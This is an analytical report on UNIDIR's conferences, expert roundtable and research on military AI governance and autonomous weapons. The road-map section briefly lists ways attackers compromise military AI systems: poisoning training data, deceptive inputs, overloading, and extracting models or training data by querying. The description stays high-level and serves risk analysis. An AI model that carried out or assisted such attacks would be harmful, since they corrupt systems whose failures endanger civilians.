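# UNIDIR's Innovations Dialogue and its wider events, research and partnerships on AI and security

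## UNIDIR and the Innovations Dialogue

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is a research institute in Geneva that studies weapons, arms control and international security. It dates from 1980 and, according to the Geneva Internet Platform, is voluntarily funded and autonomous within the UN. Its reports reflect this autonomy in a notice that the views in them are the authors' own and need not match those of the UN, the institute or its sponsors.

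UNIDIR does research, advises diplomats and brings together people who would otherwise seldom meet. Its conference report, *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), describes the institute as a "bridge between the research community and Governments". States negotiate arms control among themselves, and UNIDIR has no power to make rules. Any influence it has on military AI therefore comes from what officials learn from it and then do elsewhere.

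The Security and Technology Programme does most of UNIDIR's AI work and also covers cybersecurity and other new technologies. Since 2019 it has run the Innovations Dialogue, a yearly conference on one emerging technology and its effects on security. The 2022 and 2023 conferences focused on AI.

The talks that could produce rules take place in other forums. A group of government experts discusses lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons. UNRIC, a UN information centre, notes that states have not agreed on a definition of LAWS. The REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, began in 2023 outside the UN, and UNIDIR (2026) took part in the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution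 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirming that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, with a focus on uses other than LAWS. A second resolution, 80/58, led to informal exchanges among states in Geneva in June 2026.

### How the Dialogue works

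The Dialogue dates back to 2018, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 73/32 on what scientific and technical advances mean for security and disarmament. It aims to dispel myths about new technologies, build a shared understanding of their benefits and risks, and identify where early thinking about a risk might help. Participants do not negotiate or sign agreements there. UNIDIR (2026) lists eight editions on its page for the series.

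| Year | Date | Place | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 19 August | Geneva | Digital technologies and international security |
| 2020 | 20–21 August | Online | Life sciences, international security and disarmament |
| 2021 | 25 August | Geneva and online | Deepfakes, trust and international security |
| 2022 | 20 October | New York and online | AI disruption, peace and security |
| 2023 | 27 June | Geneva and online | The impact of artificial intelligence on future battlefields |
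| 2024 | 22 November | Geneva and online | Quantum technologies |
| 2025 | 24 November | Geneva and online | Neurotechnologies |
| 2026 | 11 November | Geneva and online | Disruption of the electromagnetic spectrum |

UNIDIR names the Security and Technology Programme as the organiser but does not describe how the programme chooses a theme. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2024* (2024) justifies the focus on quantum technologies by citing the UN's choice of 2025 as a year of quantum science and worries that states had already voiced in a UN working group on digital security. Before each of the next two editions, the institute published research related to the theme. UNIDIR's *Science and technology* (2026), a feed of its publications, lists a primer on military neurotechnology dated 4 November 2025, twenty days before the conference on that subject. UNIDIR's *Electronic Warfare and Innovations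 in Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2026) came out thirty days before the conference on the electromagnetic spectrum. The themes therefore seem to grow out of the programme's own research and to reflect what diplomats are starting to ask about.

The speakers are scientists, lawyers, company staff, officials and people from campaign groups or think tanks, and UNIDIR staff moderate nearly every panel. The 2025 edition had 17 speakers, from all the UN's regional groups, and over 600 participants. That figure includes the online audience, so it is a poor guide to how many diplomats came.

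A day at the Innovations Dialogue usually starts with the technology and ends with its governance. The programme in UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2025) is typical. Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, was to give the keynote, followed by two neuroscientists with short talks on the state of the art. Nataliya Kosmyna, of the MIT Media Lab, then had half an hour to fly a drone using a brain–computer interface, a device that turns signals from the nervous system into commands. A panel on the risks of civilian uses was to fill the rest of the morning. The afternoon was to cover military uses and their legal implications, and the last panel was on governance. For that panel, UNIDIR (2025) listed the deputy head of the UN's disarmament office, Chile's ambassador in Geneva and the director of a foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances.

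After each Dialogue, UNIDIR posts a recording and, for most editions, a conference report that its staff write panel by panel. The report on quantum technologies appeared within a month, and the one on neurotechnologies took more than four months. The reports summarize what the speakers said, and the 2025 report states that it is not an exhaustive overview of the field. These limits matter when someone cites a report as a UN finding.

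### The 2022 edition: AI disruption

AI had been part of the Dialogue from the start. In 2019 it was covered in a single day alongside quantum computing, blockchain and the Internet of Things, and an outside participant left wanting definitions. The first lesson in *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, is that experts and policymakers risk talking past each other. One panellist complained that some policymakers treat AI as a magic bullet.

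UNIDIR's first Innovations Dialogue devoted entirely to AI took place in New York. According to the conference report, *AI Disruption, Peace & Security* (Anand and He, 2023), it had 26 speakers of 15 nationalities and nearly 1,700 participants. The one-day event had six panels. The first explained what AI is, three others covered its effects on war and peace, and two covered "responsible AI", the field's name for putting ethical and legal principles into practice.

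The opening panel spent much of its time on why AI systems fail. A system can become biased through its training data, its design, or its users. The example of design bias matters most for weapons. If software sorts people into combatants and civilians, its designers can set it so that it almost never mistakes a civilian for a combatant, but it will then mistake more combatants for civilians. The opposite setting identifies more combatants but puts more civilians in danger. Unless the software is perfect, no setting removes both errors. More data may reduce them, but somebody still has to decide beforehand which error is worse.

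On the second panel, Margarita Konaev of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology described what armed forces hope to gain from AI. They hope it will speed up every step of a commander's decision cycle, from observing and understanding a situation to deciding and acting. They also hope it will help scattered forces coordinate, let machines operate where people would not survive, and make target recognition more precise. The risks are closely tied to these benefits. Faster decisions leave less time to notice a mistake, so a crisis may escalate by accident. Software can fail in the clutter of a battlefield, or an adversary can fool it. Systems that keep learning during an operation tend to perform better but become harder to understand and predict.

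Two of the other panellists were cautious for practical reasons. Martin Hagström, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, said armed forces typically need 10 to 15 years to buy and deploy a technology, and at least two years on the fastest track, while AI changes yearly or monthly. Kerstin Vignard, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, advised governments to ask which problems suit AI, since not every problem needs it.

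The report describes military uses of AI in 2022 as "rudimentary and not at scale", with intelligence and surveillance the most prominent. That assessment was out of date by 2025, when the Secretary-General's annual report to the United Nations on science and technology described some states as testing or fielding swarming systems and uncrewed vehicles that navigate by themselves.

The third panel took AI together with other dangerous technologies. In cybersecurity AI already sifts large numbers of alerts, so that analysts can attend to the serious ones, but it also helps attackers work at scale. In biology it speeds up the search for drugs and vaccines, and researchers had recently shown that drug-discovery software could be misused to design harmful agents. The nuclear discussion, with Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, and Li Bin of Tsinghua University, is the most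 interesting of these. Better surveillance helps one state find another's nuclear forces. The first state may feel safer for it, while the second has reason to fear a first strike, and so a purely defensive-looking improvement in early warning can leave both worse off. On the other side of the ledger, AI could help inspectors check that states keep to their treaties. (The agenda also listed outer space. The report has no section on it.)

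The fourth panel was about peacemaking. The UN's political department had worked since 2019 with Remesh, a company whose platform lets up to 1,000 people answer questions anonymously in their own dialect and rate one another's proposals. The software identifies the proposals with the most support and shows which groups back them. In 2020 the UN envoy's office for Yemen consulted over 500 Yemenis this way, a third of them women. Most of the obstacles were practical, such as power cuts, poor connections and the price of a phone. A more sensitive problem is that people in a war zone may mistake analysis of their online conversations for mass surveillance.

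The rest of the day was about responsible AI. The speakers agreed that principles are not enough and described what their own organisations had added to them. The US Department of Defense had a plan with more than 60 lines of work. Sony had made an ethics assessment a compulsory part of quality control for its electronics. Microsoft, which also helps to fund the programme, had a team that reviews sensitive uses. These accounts come from the organisations themselves, and the report contains no evidence of how well the procedures work.

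Anand and He record hardly any open disagreement. They mention a debate over which nuclear command decisions need a human and which a machine could make, though there was general agreement that people should make the critical ones. But they write up each panel largely in one voice and leave most of the names to footnotes, so readers cannot tell who held which view. The speakers included people from the Pentagon, Tsinghua and the Russian security firm Kaspersky, and they probably disagreed more than the text suggests.

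For the military side the report ends up with four recommendations:

- bring companies, academics and civil society into the discussion of AI combined with other dual-use technologies;
- make sure that military operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human oversight, judgement and control";
- manage the spread of knowledge that malicious actors could use;
- set up testing, monitoring and verification to catch misuse.

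It also urges governments to align their civilian and military rules, because civilian companies build much of what armed forces use. The four points are hard to object to, but none names a forum or a legal instrument, and the word "appropriate" leaves unclear how much human control is enough.

### The 2023 edition: AI on the battlefield

The next Dialogue was much more concrete. UNIDIR (2023) explained that there was already plenty of theory about military AI and that discussions now had to address specific settings. So there was one panel each on land, naval and air warfare, and a fourth on cyber, space and the "cognitive" domain, meaning operations aimed at what people believe.

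The speakers changed too. The 2022 panel on military operations consisted of researchers. The 2023 speakers included a colonel from Japan's ground forces, a Brazilian naval commander, and lawyers from the Red Cross and from Australia's joint operations headquarters. The air panel had both the Airbus manager in charge of FCAS, a European combat aircraft programme, and the German defence ministry official who plans for it.

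The closing panel asked whether states need a regular institutional dialogue on AI in the military domain, what form and purpose it should have if so, and what else states could do if not. The panelists were in a position to act on an answer: the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, an assistant secretary from the US State Department, a senior Dutch official and a South Korean ambassador. The Netherlands and South Korea had organized the first REAIM summit earlier that year. No Chinese or Russian official was on the panel, although a researcher from a Russian think tank had spoken in the previous session.

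Eighteen months later, the General Assembly passed resolution 79/239. The exchanges of June 2026 are the closest thing so far to what the panel discussed, though they were informal and fell short of a standing mechanism. The panel may not have caused these developments, since the same governments were pressing the subject in several places at once.

### After 2023: other themes, and AI by the side door

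No later Dialogue has taken AI as its theme. UNIDIR instead started separate events on AI: RAISE, an expert roundtable, in March 2024, and the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in 2025. Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026) lists the second conference for 18–19 June 2026.

UNIDIR argued for each of the new themes on its merits and gave no reason for moving on from AI. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly good one, that UNIDIR divided the work between the Dialogue and its AI events. The timing fits, and so does the stated purpose of the events. UNIDIR wants the Dialogue to catch security problems before they are established, but by its own account it held the first global conference ahead of the deadline for states' views under resolution 79/239, when AI was already an established problem with a UN process attached. The website also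 separates them. The menu on UNIDIR's *Electromagnetic disruption, peace and security* (2026), as elsewhere on the site, lists the roundtable and the global conference under the institute's Centre of Excellence on AI, but not the Dialogue. The change of theme could also be routine, since the series was always meant to move from one technology to another and was due for a change after deepfakes (which are themselves a product of AI) and two AI editions.

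AI has kept coming up as a component of other technologies, as in the 2025 report. Machine learning improves the decoding of brain signals, and people can already pilot a four-legged robot or an aerial drone with an off-the-shelf wearable. Military laboratories are looking at direct links between soldiers' brains and uncrewed systems. Yet the report describes interfaces that users wear outside the skull and deliberately control as slow, noisy and inaccurate. If software has to guess an operator's intent, it is less clear what it means for the operator to be in control. The report has a subsection on AI, neurotechnology and human control.

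The link with the 2026 theme is more direct. The electromagnetic spectrum is the range of frequencies that radio, radar and satellite navigation use, and armies jam it to cut drones off from their pilots. UNIDIR's *Electronic warfare and its implications for uncrewed systems* (2026), the record of an online briefing that March, describes two ways to keep a drone working without a radio link. Its makers can run a fibre-optic cable to it, which a jammer cannot reach, or put enough AI on board for it to carry on alone. Taken far enough, the second solution produces a drone that finds, selects and attacks its target with no human involved in real time. On this view, LAWS are partly a by-product of jamming, and a state may end up with them without having decided that it wanted autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, had earlier said in a talk reported by JIIA (2025), a Japanese foreign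 policy institute, that most drones still have a remote pilot but that crowded battlefields are creating momentum towards autonomy.

The briefing was part of the Science and Technology Watchtower, a project through which UNIDIR (2026) monitors new technologies for disarmament. It is unclear how much of the briefing's argument reached the Dialogue on 11 November. No panel title in the agenda, published in UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2026* (2026), mentions AI. The panels covered battlefield connectivity, the harm that jamming does to civilians, and arms control, with diplomats from Pakistan and South Korea on the arms control panel. The last panel included the UN agencies for telecommunications, aviation and shipping, whose users lose their signals when armies jam them. The agenda lists the questions and speakers, and a conference report with the speakers' answers should follow if UNIDIR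 keeps to its usual practice.

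## The expert roundtable and the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics

UNIDIR began its separate series of AI events in March 2024 with the first meeting of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), held at the Bellagio Center in Italy. It runs RAISE with Microsoft. According to UNIDIR, most participants came from companies and research institutions. A few came from governments because the second REAIM summit was six months away. The participants' job was to review how armed forces and security services use AI and to pick the subjects where guidance would help most.

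They picked six. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a policy brief for the summit, explain them roughly as follows:

- Knowledge and capacity-building (at first just "building a knowledge base"): states use the same words differently, so officials need a common stock of definitions and known risks.
- Trust-building: governments need grounds to trust one another, the technology, and the people who make and command it.
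- The human element: people shape a system at every stage, from the design of its controls to the training of its operators, and nobody has agreed which of these roles matter most.
- Data practices: poor data can make a system unlawful to use, for instance if it takes every armed man for a fighter in a place where civilians carry guns.
- Life cycle management: responsibility starts with design and purchase and lasts until disposal, since a state that sells off an old system may pass on its faults.
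- Destabilization: AI can feed arms races, disinformation and the spread of weapons, even when nobody intends it.

On the first theme, Afina and Persi Paoli promised that UNIDIR would keep a "living" lexicon of how different states use terms such as autonomy and control, along with a taxonomy of the risks that worry them. They thought universal definitions were unachievable, so the lexicon would record disagreements without settling them. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review the legality of each new weapon. Afina and Persi Paoli explained that one review may not be enough, because a system that keeps learning may change after it passes. Most of their other recommendations are for studies, platforms and guidelines, often with no deadline and no one named to do the work.

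### Who belongs to RAISE

The roundtable's web page, UNIDIR's *RAISE*, lists 26 members. Half are researchers, either independent or at universities, think tanks and laboratories. Six work for companies: two for Microsoft and one each for Hitachi, Fujitsu and the British AI firms Advai and Cassi AI. Three work for the UN, two of them at UNIDIR, and one works for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Only three come from national governments, one each from the Dutch foreign ministry and the defence ministries of Kenya and Singapore.

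Six members have their main institution in Asia, five in the United States, five in western Europe, two in Africa, and one each in Russia, Israel and Latin America. Four work for international organisations in Geneva, and one lists no institution. The two Chinese members are at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the Russian member is at the country's Diplomatic Academy. India and Pakistan have one think-tank researcher each. Experts from all these countries rarely appear on one list, though most of the members are scholars who cannot commit their governments to anything.

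The count is also incomplete, because some members chose not to be listed publicly. Officials and company staff probably have more reason than academics to stay off such a list, so the full group may be less academic than the published list.

RAISE has continued alongside the conferences. In June 2025, Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR moderated a RAISE session with people from universities, industry, humanitarian organisations, armed forces and the judiciary, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*.

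### AISE25: the six themes in public

UNIDIR held the first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics (AISE25) in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025, a few weeks before states' views were due under resolution 79/239. The agenda in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* gave each of the six themes its own session. Anyone could attend, but a fairly small group chose much of what attendees heard. All five members of the jury that reviewed proposals from the open call are on the published list of 26 RAISE members, and eleven of those 26 spoke, moderated or introduced a session.

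UNIDIR published the written results of AISE25 in 2026, over a year after the event and ahead of the second conference. The three "AISE Markers" reports cover governance, technology and use cases. The governance report cites a news item from 21 April 2026. By then, the deadline for states' views had long passed and the General Assembly had adopted resolution 80/58. If AISE25 influenced states' submissions, it did so through the people who attended or watched.

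#### Four national approaches

In *Benchmark I*, the governance report, Afina and Mannsperger compare the approaches of four states. Each description is based on one official's remarks, so it shows how a government presents itself, which may differ from how it behaves.

Jeroen van der Vlugt, who spoke for the Dutch defence ministry, said that data governance (deciding who is responsible for which data, and under what rules) takes about 80 per cent of the effort of making an AI system work. The ministry is therefore starting with logistics and business operations, where its records are best organized, and will turn to autonomous systems and battlefield decisions later. It does not assume that AI is always the right tool. The Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships targets incoming missiles largely by itself, but it runs on an optimization algorithm that the ministry finds more reliable for that job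 than a more elaborate AI system. Afina and Mannsperger's technology report, *Benchmark II*, recounts that tens of thousands of Dutch military personnel were using public chatbots before the ministry built a version cut off from the internet.

Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, argued that a state does not learn the habits needed for responsible use if it buys a finished product and adds safeguards afterwards. The Emirates prefer to develop technology jointly and share the intellectual property, as they did with South Korea on their first remote-sensing satellites. They also work with partners on both sides of geopolitical divides.

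Singapore's four principles for military AI are that it should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. Pak Shun Ng, a RAISE member from its defence ministry, objected to training for officials that covers only the risks of AI and drifts towards bans. On this view, a state that learns only about risks has to rely on other people's conclusions.

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, talked more about relations between the major powers than about domestic policy, and above all about trust. China's approach depends on what other governments do, while the Dutch, Emirati and Singaporean approaches can go ahead without a treaty.

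#### Agreement on principles, less on their meaning

The speakers agreed that armed forces already use AI, so the question is how they should use it. They also agreed that existing international law applies and that rules lag behind the technology. Like speakers at the 2022 Dialogue, they said that principles are not enough and that procurement officers and commanders need specific guidance.

There was less agreement on what the principles mean. Kerstin Vignard, a panellist at the 2022 Dialogue, and Jane Pinelis, a colleague at Johns Hopkins, distinguished two terms that people often confuse. "Responsible AI" is a set of requirements, while "AI assurance" is the process of measuring whether a system meets them. Without assurance, the requirements are only good intentions, and if the requirements are unsound, the process could certify a harmful system. They added that defence organisations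 borrowed "responsible AI" from civilian industry but gave less weight to privacy, explainability and social well-being and more to reliability and safety. Delegations that endorse "responsible AI" can therefore mean different things by it.

Ben Fawcett of Advai divided the testing of a military system into three parts. Reliability tests check whether the system performs as its maker claims, robustness tests check whether it copes with conditions unlike its training data, and security tests check whether it withstands deliberate attack. A few false alarms may be enough to make commanders hesitate, so an attacker need not break the system. Advai's business is evaluating AI systems and it helped sponsor the conference, so it has an interest in promoting such testing, but the distinction between the three kinds of test is sound.

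Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) described a conflict-forecasting system that its users did not trust, even though its predictions were measurably accurate. They concluded that the users were right to distrust it, because nobody could question its outputs or tell how it might fail. They proposed a system that people can audit, stop and understand, and that raises an alarm when something unusual happens.

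The sharpest disagreement was over the human element. In a message to the conference, the UN Secretary-General said that humans must always keep control of life-and-death decisions. Afina, speaking on a panel, pointed out that current treaty and customary humanitarian law does not specifically require human involvement. Jovana Davidovic of PRIO argued that what matters is whether a system carries out an appropriate human intention, which does not require a person to press the final button.

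Davidovic also offered what may be the most useful idea in the three reports. Afina and Mannsperger explain in *Benchmark III*, the report on use cases, that any rule requiring human involvement should specify what the involvement is for, what form it takes, and at which stage of targeting it happens. The right form and stage can depend on the purpose. A named commander's approval of the mission may be enough to hold someone responsible afterwards, but safety requires somebody with the time and information to call off a strike. A phrase like "meaningful human control" leaves all of this open, which is part of its appeal to diplomats but makes compliance hard to check.

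Speakers on different panels also differed on where states should negotiate. Song Si-jin, South Korea's disarmament ambassador, presented REAIM as an incubator where norms could develop gradually. Earlier that day, Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy had warned that states left out of a framework keep the incentive and the standing to contest it later.

Press coverage made the meeting sound more united than it was. According to UN News' *AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2025), disarmament experts and leaders of big technology companies insisted that the AI race needs to slow down, but Afina and Mannsperger attribute the case against moving fast to one speaker, Jibu Elias of Mozilla. Arnaud Valli of the defence company Comand AI stressed that companies answer to the market and that regulation in one country does not stop development in another.

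#### The view from states that buy AI

Speakers on the regional perspectives and capacity-building panels described the position of countries that mostly buy AI or live with its effects. Some of these countries' problems get little attention in the debate on autonomous weapons. Jason Dass of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general's office asked whether domestic courts would admit evidence from AI surveillance, which tends to spread from armies to police forces. Francisco Rodríguez, a researcher at FLACSO Ecuador, reported that confidentiality clauses in procurement contracts keep outsiders from learning which systems Latin American forces are developing. A speaker discussing the India–China border suggested a bilateral mechanism for AI-related incidents there, since a surveillance system that misidentifies people or vehicles could cause an escalation.

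Afina and Mannsperger conclude from this that a state without the expertise to evaluate a system cannot govern it, even if it takes part in every forum. This is a fair criticism of diplomacy in general, including UNIDIR's conferences, because joining a panel does not give a ministry the engineers to test what it buys.

The three reports end with questions for the next conference. How reliable must a system be before armed forces deploy it, and who should test it? When do systems that are safe on their own become unsafe together, as commanders link products from several companies and countries? What role should humans have in uses other than weapons, such as intelligence analysis? And what form should UN work on military AI take?

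### AISE26: an open call and a wider programme

AISE26 met on 18–19 June 2026, immediately after three days of informal exchanges among states under resolution 80/58. This suited delegates who were already in Geneva, but it reversed the order of 2025, so the conference could not inform the exchanges. Four webinars came earlier, between 29 May and 15 June. UNIDIR describes them as covering hidden risks of frontier AI, the concepts of intent, control and judgment, the role of small and middle powers, and biosecurity. Davidovic spoke again, this time on whether AI agents could end human judgment in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike.

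According to UNIDIR, most of the programme came from an open call for abstracts. The programme had four clusters in place of the six themes. "Technology 101" covered subjects such as bias, testing and AI agents. "Applications and integration" ranged from attacks on AI that analyses satellite images to mental-health tools for veterans. "Stakeholder perspectives" covered investors, companies and regional views, and the final cluster covered US–China norms, links with other disarmament fields and the way ahead.

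The programme had about 60 speakers besides UNIDIR's own staff. Sixteen items were lightning talks of about five minutes, while Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, had 40 minutes. Companies were well represented, with Palantir, Helsing, Kongsberg, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco among them. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was on the programme, though a Google employee had spoken in 2025. Apart from Kenya's technology envoy, diplomats spoke for states only in the last 100 minutes, on two panels of three.

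One panel discussed how international norms become company practice, the problem that UNIDIR's later framework for industry is meant to solve. It included Helsing and Kongsberg, which both sell military systems, as well as Microsoft, the UN human rights office and a smaller technology firm.

IBM's Phaedra Boinodiris invited participants to contribute to a crowdsourcing exercise at a stand during both lunch breaks, and on the second afternoon presented a "live requirements blueprint" for AI in security and defence. This was the closest the programme came to a joint product, although the people who stopped at the stand were not a representative group and the result did not bind any state. UNIDIR's event page links to a recording of the conference but not to an outcome report. If UNIDIR follows the pattern of AISE25, it will publish a written account shortly before the next edition.

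### Trust between major powers, from Bellagio to AISE26

Trust between states was a general aim at Bellagio. Afina and Persi Paoli recommended that states exchange practices, adopt confidence-building measures (voluntary steps, such as sharing information, that lower the risk of miscalculation) and take the politics out of the subject. In discussing trust, they did not blame any country for the lack of it.

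The trust session at AISE25 was a panel of six ambassadors, including Shen Jian of China. In Afina and Mannsperger's account, the argument was that when powers distrust one another, they develop AI in isolation, without common norms or any view of each other's work. Their separate technologies would then erode the common ground that UN forums depend on, until every side was exposed to systems that escape human governance. Shen blamed the distrust on export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to contain China, and said other countries were under pressure to join them. China proposes regulating military AI in tiers and giving all states broad access to the technology, arguing that gaps in development become gaps in security.

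Export controls may well deepen distrust, but that argument is also convenient for China, which would gain if the controls were removed. Governments that restrict exports justify the controls by saying an importer could put the technology to military use, so they see distrust as the cause of the controls.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, proposed more modest steps that could start before anyone settles this dispute, such as sharing methods of risk assessment and testing systems in realistic conditions. Joon Baek of Columbia University explained that stronger guarantees are difficult because AI capabilities, unlike nuclear tests, leave no physical traces that outsiders can detect. Of the three things AI needs (data, algorithms and computing hardware), hardware is the easiest to track, because few companies make the chips, the chips have serial numbers and export controls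 already cover them. The most practical route to verification therefore involves the export controls that Shen complained about, which are China's main grievance. This supports Baek's conclusion that some trust has to come first.

Differences in terminology also hinder dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told AISE25 that in unofficial US–China talks a single Chinese term had covered both "AI safety" and "AI security", and that the delegations understood "automatic" and "autonomous" differently. Xiao wanted a shared glossary. The Bellagio meeting a year earlier had led UNIDIR to promise a lexicon.

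AISE26 replaced the session on trust with a half-hour discussion of building US–China norms for AI and national security. The speakers were now scholars rather than ambassadors: Xiao, David Edelman of MIT and the Brookings Institution, and Tim Rutherford of the Minderoo Foundation. Agreeing on norms is a narrower aim than building trust and perhaps a more realistic one, since rivals can agree on a rule without trusting each other. Tsinghua and Brookings run the unofficial, or track-2, talks that Xiao had described. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At AISE25 Guangyu Qiao-Franco of Radboud University had given track-2 talks part of the credit for that agreement, which is plausible but hard to prove.

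Shen returned in 2026 for the closing panel, on what different stakeholders should do. No American diplomat was on the agenda of either conference, so China complained about export controls without a reply from the government most responsible for them.

### Attendance and influence

UNIDIR's attendance figures are weak evidence of reach. Before AISE25, UNIDIR announced that the event "will bring together nearly 500 participants". Afterwards it published much the same text in the past tense, with the same number. Nothing in the later text suggests that anyone counted again, though the estimate may have been right, or the figure may count registrations.

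UNIDIR claims that the 2026 conference "reached over 320,000 people worldwide" but does not explain how it measured this. The figure is more than 640 times the one for 2025 and about 15 times the 21,000 participants that UNIDIR (2026) reports for all its 2025 events combined. It is very unlikely to be a count of people who attended or watched a session. It more likely counts views of social media posts, which are not a measure of participation.

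UNIDIR describes the conferences, which do not negotiate agreements, as a place for neutral dialogue between technical experts and policymakers and a "channel for substantive input" into national and international rule-making. Before AISE26 took place, UNIDIR wrote that it "serves" as a "catalyst for action", and later changed the verb to "served". Neither version names a submission, resolution or national policy that drew on the conferences. The better evidence of a link to the negotiations is that Shen Jian and Song Si-jin, who represent China and South Korea in Geneva's disarmament talks, spoke at both conferences.

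## Research on military AI and autonomous weapons

UNIDIR's research on military AI began with autonomous weapons, before the institute held conferences on AI. Two reports by Arthur Holland Michel, *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) and *Known Unknowns* (2021), examine how a military can know what a machine-learning system will do, a problem that underlies most of the later work.

### Predicting a system and understanding it

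*The Black Box, Unlocked* is about predictability and understandability. A system is predictable to the extent that people can tell in advance what it will do, and understandable to the extent that they can tell why. A system can be one without the other. An engineer can fully explain how a landmine works, but the soldiers who lay it cannot predict who will step on it. A neural network, which learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules, may perform steadily over thousands of trials for reasons its designers cannot reconstruct.

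An army might train a drone's software to recognise enemy tanks using pictures taken in a desert. If the software is right 95 times out of 100 in desert trials, the crew can predict fairly well how it will do in a desert, but nobody knows which features it uses to identify the tanks. It may have learned the shape of a turret, or that tanks leave broad tracks in sand, which would produce much the same score.

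*Known Unknowns* is about failures that occur when a system meets data unlike the data it learned from. Suppose an army trains and tests a drone's software to recognise tanks in the desert, then moves the drone to a snowy front. The software will probably go on sorting everything it sees into tanks and other things, with no sign that anything has changed. It may cope if it learned to recognise turrets, but if it learned to recognise tracks, it will treat a farmer's tractor crossing a snowy field as a target. The army cannot tell from the desert test score which of these will happen, but an engineer who understood the software could. Commanders can be sure that a battlefield will contain something missing from the training data, but they cannot list it beforehand.

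Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, apply the same contrast between desert and snow to exports. Allies share models and training data, so a system that one country tested in its own conditions may go into service in quite different ones, where the test results do not apply.

### From weapons to all military uses

Until recently, diplomats discussing military AI focused almost entirely on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Two UNIDIR reports from 2023 had a wider scope. Sarah Grand-Clément's *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* surveyed military uses of AI other than weapons, such as logistics and training. Ioana Puscas's *AI and International Security* catalogued the risks and explored confidence-building measures that might reduce them.

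The wider scope makes sense because software that only advises people can also lead to deaths. If the tank software only puts a mark on an officer's screen, it is not an autonomous weapon. But the man on the tractor is in much the same danger if the officer has ten seconds to decide and usually trusts the mark.

UNIDIR's research on military AI relies mostly on documents and consultations. *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2024) drew on that year's regional consultations about responsible military AI. Afina attended all five meetings of a later round and drew on them in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). A 2025 background paper by Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska collected the views of states and scholars on how humanitarian law applies to LAWS. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026) announced a compendium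 of scenarios in which armed forces might use such weapons and find it hard to comply with the law. These methods are good for finding out what governments think and fear, but much less so for finding out how well the systems work, which armed forces and manufacturers tend not to disclose.

The phrase "military domain" also proved difficult in the consultations, because soldiers in some countries guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver medicines, while in others they only fight wars. Persi Paoli and colleagues sort these activities into four groups: armed conflict, other operations that need force (such as counter-piracy), support for national security, and assistance such as disaster relief. They want international rules to allow for these differences. One drawback, which they do not dwell on, is that the same border-surveillance software could fall under a rule on military AI in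 one country but not in another, depending on whether soldiers or police operate it.

### The 2025 road map

*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which UNIDIR published in July 2025, brings this research together and proposes ten steps for governments. It describes opportunities in command, intelligence, autonomy, logistics, training and administration. Planning software could test options against limits that an officer sets on territory, time and harm to civilians. Other systems could sift satellite images, predict when a vehicle will break down, or play a realistic enemy in an exercise.

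The boldest claim is that AI could help armed forces obey humanitarian law, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that software could combine blast radius, population density and timing to advise a commander on whether an attack meets this test. They add that a growing number of states think such assessments might become more objective. That is plausible for the estimate of harm. But the law also requires someone to weigh the value of the military advantage against civilian lives, and that judgement can't be derived from data.

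The risks fall into three categories: technology, attackers and users. The technological risks include poor data, opacity, and tests that go out of date as a system learns. Attackers can corrupt the training data, feed the system deceptive images, or overload it with requests that exhaust its computing power. They can also copy a model by querying it repeatedly, or extract private information about its training data. Some users accept whatever the machine suggests, while others ignore it altogether.

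The security risks include arms races, the spread of AI to armed groups, and "flash wars", in which two sides' systems react to each other so fast that a crisis escalates before commanders can intervene. The road map discusses large language models, the subject of a 2024 primer by Puscas, both as part of command systems that suggest options to staff and as a source of disinformation in bulk. This part of the road map is going out of date fastest. It described AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, as "on the horizon", and by June 2026 they were on the programme of AISE26.

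The third heading covers law, policy and ethics, including who is responsible if a decision aid misclassifies a building and a crew unlawfully destroys it. Military law assumes human intent at each level of command, but software makes it harder to trace an act back to an order. Companies are even harder to hold responsible because international law addresses states and individuals, so lawyers are looking at contracts and at companies' human rights duties.

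The road map is "evidence-based" according to its subtitle, but its evidence is narrower than that phrase implies. The reference list has 18 UNIDIR publications and, under external publications, a single paper by Afina and Grand-Clément, who also contributed to the road map. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe no incident in which a named military system failed. Their evidence of bias comes from civilian AI, and they call the flash war a "perverse yet plausible scenario". Military secrecy explains much of this, and the arguments may still be right. But diplomats cannot learn from the document how often these systems go wrong, and it is better read as a careful summary of UNIDIR's own research and consultations.

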